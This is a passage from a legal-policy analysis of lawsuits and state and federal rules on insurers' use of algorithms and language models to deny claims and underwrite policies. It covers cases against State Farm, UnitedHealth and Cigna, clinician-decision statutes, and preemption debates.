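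In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the plaintiffs allege that State Farm's fraud-prediction program was biased against Black homeowners and that they had to do more than white homeowners to get their claims paid. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the court dismissed two of the plaintiffs' theories in September 2023. One failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that State Farm made their homes "unavailable", and the other because the section they cited does not cover insurers.

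A third theory survived, under a section that bans discrimination in the terms and services connected with housing. The court thought homeowners insurance was closely enough related to home sales for that section to apply. It also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged disparate impact, because they cited statistics and connected them to State Farm's algorithms.

The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2024, a magistrate judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether the alleged tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure" either. The judge limited the first stage of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones, and left statistical data on claims for the second stage. An inventory like the one Colorado requires of life, auto and health insurers would have shortened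 the first stage considerably.

**Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth.** The plaintiffs, who had Medicare Advantage (Medicare plans run by private insurers), allege that UnitedHealth breached their insurance agreements by using nH Predict to deny care. Federal Medicare law blocked several of their state-law claims. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

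The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company expected to gain from it, whether anyone designed it to replace doctors' judgment, and how the company's AI Review Board supervised it. UnitedHealth can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs will not be able to enter a patient's details and see what changes the result. A plaintiff with a similar order against an insurer that used a language model might get its review board's minutes but be unable to run the removal check described earlier.

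The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using the tool and the company behind it. That timing makes the allegation more plausible but does not show that the tool caused the increase or that the denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth later asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a rate filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the amendment on September 1, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026).

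In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to reject claims in batches without opening patients' files. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) repeats their figures of more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of review, compared with 25,000 hours if doctors had spent five minutes on each claim.

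The plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits failed because they did not identify plan terms entitling them to the money. Their claim for breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, survived. Cigna's plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that a director who used PxDx met this requirement. The court rejected that argument because it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

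Three of the plaintiffs could not pursue this claim because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not reviewed their cases. Whether someone can sue can therefore depend on which system made the decision, and they may find that out too late. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleged that he learned about Cigna's use of PxDx from a news article more than five years after his 2018 denial, but his plan set a three-year limit on lawsuits.

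At this stage, a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026.

Both health cases depend on what the insurer promised about who would decide. To avoid such legal claims, an insurer could rewrite its documents to let software make denials, unless state law forbids it.

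### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Before insurers adopted language models, California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to deny or modify a request for care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must also be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved".

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies this principle to AI. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Any tool a health plan uses in its review must use the individual patient's information and may not rely only on data about groups. The law also forbids using the tool in a way that discriminates.

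A California health plan can still let a language model summarize records or approve requests. The word "delay" is harder to apply. If a model approves some requests immediately and the rest wait a week for a human reviewer, a patient could argue that the model delayed care, and the plan could answer that human review always takes time.

Other states have chosen different wording, and the differences matter when a model only makes a recommendation:

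- Nebraska forbids AI from being the sole basis for a denial, so a reviewer may give a model's recommendation some weight.
- Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", which could rule out even a recommendation that a doctor then accepts.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

These laws do not apply to everyone with health coverage. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage, and ERISA generally prevents state insurance law from applying to self-funded plans, in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Most Americans with coverage through work are in such plans. For employer plans that buy insurance, the Cigna ruling favors the states. The court held that ERISA did not displace California's clinician rule, because the rule regulates insurance by changing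 what insurers and customers may agree to. For example, they cannot agree to a cheaper policy that lets software decide what is medically necessary.

More rules may follow. Connecticut's comptroller announced AI rules for state employees' health plans in September 2026 and wants the legislature to apply similar rules to all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A New Jersey bill would bar insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a home, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*).

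None of these laws would help the invented life insurance applicant, whose case involves neither a request for care nor a claim.

### Whether a human signature is enough

If a model's refusal letter cites a civil judgment that had no effect on the decision, the stated reason is still false when an underwriter signs the letter without looking at the file. The Cigna ruling supports this view, although it concerned plan terms and a California health statute, and the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

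As in underwriting, real review can fix the problem. If a doctor reads the patient's records and denies the request because the plan requires physical therapy before surgery, the denial letter can give that reason instead of the model's. An insurer would be wise to record what the doctor read and how long the review took, since the Cigna plaintiffs relied heavily on the average review time of 1.2 seconds.

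Bias is harder to correct because the reviewer may not be able to see it. An underwriter who reads "doubtful adherence to treatment" cannot know that the model would have used milder words for an applicant with a different name. Under a law based on effects, such as Colorado's, the underwriter's good faith is no defense if the final decisions disadvantage a protected group.

The insurer has a better argument where the law requires intent. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a supervisor's bias leads an unbiased manager to fire someone. A plaintiff could try to extend this reasoning to a biased model. But the supervisor in *Staub* had a motive and meant to get the worker fired, and a court may be unwilling to attribute motive or intent to software. The plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence that managers knew about the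 bias and kept using the model.

### Who can sue and who can punish

State insurance departments have the broadest powers. They can demand records, order an insurer to stop a practice, impose fines and, in serious cases, suspend a license. Consumers usually have to sue under some other law. The NAIC's model act on claims settlement states that it creates no private right to sue, and in 1988 California's Supreme Court largely barred private suits under that state's version. A few states, including Washington and Florida, let policyholders sue over some unfair claims practices.

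| Who is harmed | Possible legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder with a denied claim | Breach of contract or bad faith | Must show that the insurer broke the policy's terms or acted unreasonably |
| Member of an employer's health plan | ERISA | Must identify the plan terms that the insurer violated |
| Homeowner | Fair Housing Act | Covers insurance only through its connection with housing |
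| Applicant refused because of race | Section 1981, a federal civil rights law on contracts | Must prove intent |
| Applicant refused without reasons | State laws based on NAIC model #670 | Applies only in some states |

The last row matters most for the duty to explain. California's law based on #670 lets a person ask a court to enforce the right to reasons for an adverse underwriting decision. The invented applicant could therefore get a court order for specific reasons, but not compensation for going without those reasons or without a life insurance policy. The federal notice is harder to enforce because most courts have held that a 2003 amendment ended private suits over the Fair Credit Reporting Act's adverse action notices, which leaves enforcement to government agencies.

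California's unfair competition law also lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws. The Cigna plaintiffs used it to enforce the clinician rule. Plaintiffs can win court orders and the return of money under this law, but not ordinary damages.

Groups that test companies for discrimination may also lack standing to sue. In February 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair-housing organization's suit over a tenant-screening algorithm and held that the organization had no standing (Whitford, 2026, *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal*). An advocacy group could run matched-pair tests on an insurer's website and find a large racial gap, yet still need an affected customer to bring the case.

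### The McCarran-Ferguson Act as a shield

The McCarran-Ferguson Act mainly protects state insurance regulation, but insurers also use it against federal civil rights claims. In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a federal law that isn't specifically about insurance can apply to insurers if it neither conflicts directly with state regulation nor interferes with a state's policy or administration.

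State Farm argued in Huskey that the Act barred the homeowners' claims. The court disagreed but accepted that the answer could change as the case developed. A rule against racial bias in claims handling is fairly easy to reconcile with state insurance law, which also forbids racial discrimination. A suit asking a federal court to recalculate premiums that a state had approved would be more likely to interfere with the state's system.

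By contrast, Congress has displaced most state law for Medicare Advantage plans. In July 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a state-law suit over how UnitedHealth markets these plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*).

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" (Levy, 2026, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*). It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic rules and threatened to restrict some federal grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, a category that could include much of insurance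 regulation. By June 2026, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government would have to persuade a court. One likely argument is that a state's AI rules burden interstate commerce. That argument would be weak against insurance rules, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets states regulate insurance even when doing so affects interstate commerce.

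In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development". According to *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026), it would still let states regulate how people use AI. Levy reported that the draft drew heavy criticism from leading members of both parties.

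The draft's distinction between developing and using AI would leave most insurance rules in force. An insurer that asks a language model whether to refuse an applicant is using AI, so a state could still require the insurer to test the results and explain the refusal. The draft would bar states from requiring an AI company to test its model before releasing it. The NAIC's proposed vendor registry falls between development and use, as would a state rule on how an insurer trains its own model on old claims.

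A broader federal statute overriding "state AI laws" might not reach insurance either. If it didn't mention insurance, the McCarran-Ferguson Act would arguably leave state insurance laws in force. Bulletins might be less secure than statutes, because the Act protects laws that a state has enacted.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have become less likely to bring cases based on unequal outcomes. In April 2025, Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and a year later the CFPB removed the disparate impact test from its lending regulation.

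The order did not change the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in a case about housing in Dallas, that the Act allows disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs such as those in Huskey can still bring them, but they must pay for their own lawyers and experts, and they lack an agency's power to investigate before filing suit. The federal retreat also leaves state laws in place, including Colorado's insurance statute, so more of the enforcement falls to state regulators.

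The December order criticized Colorado's original general AI law on similar grounds, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 but kept its insurance statute. The criticism is somewhat persuasive against an insurance rule that demands equal refusal rates regardless of risk, but much less so against Colorado's insurance statute, which permits a disparity that the risk reasonably explains.

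### National rules or state control

The administration argues that having many separate state rules will slow American companies in competing with China. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology firms, wants Congress to set one national standard. For insurers, the practical case for a single standard is stronger than the argument about China. A life insurer that uses the same model in every state may have to run a race test in Colorado and search for less discriminatory alternatives in New York. If it changes the model to satisfy one state, it has to check the results in the others.

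Public Citizen, a consumer group, says the federal government has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections, and criticizes the House draft for not addressing algorithmic discrimination. States can also learn from one another. Texas and Nebraska have different rules on how far a doctor may rely on AI, and a few years of complaints and appeals could show whose rules work better.

State control is the better choice for now, mainly because the states already have the examiners, licensing powers and claims records. No federal agency supervises insurers' underwriting in the same way. If a national rule displaced state law without creating such an agency, refused applicants would have fewer officials to complain to. The states could ease much of the burden on insurers by accepting one another's test results and using the same definitions.
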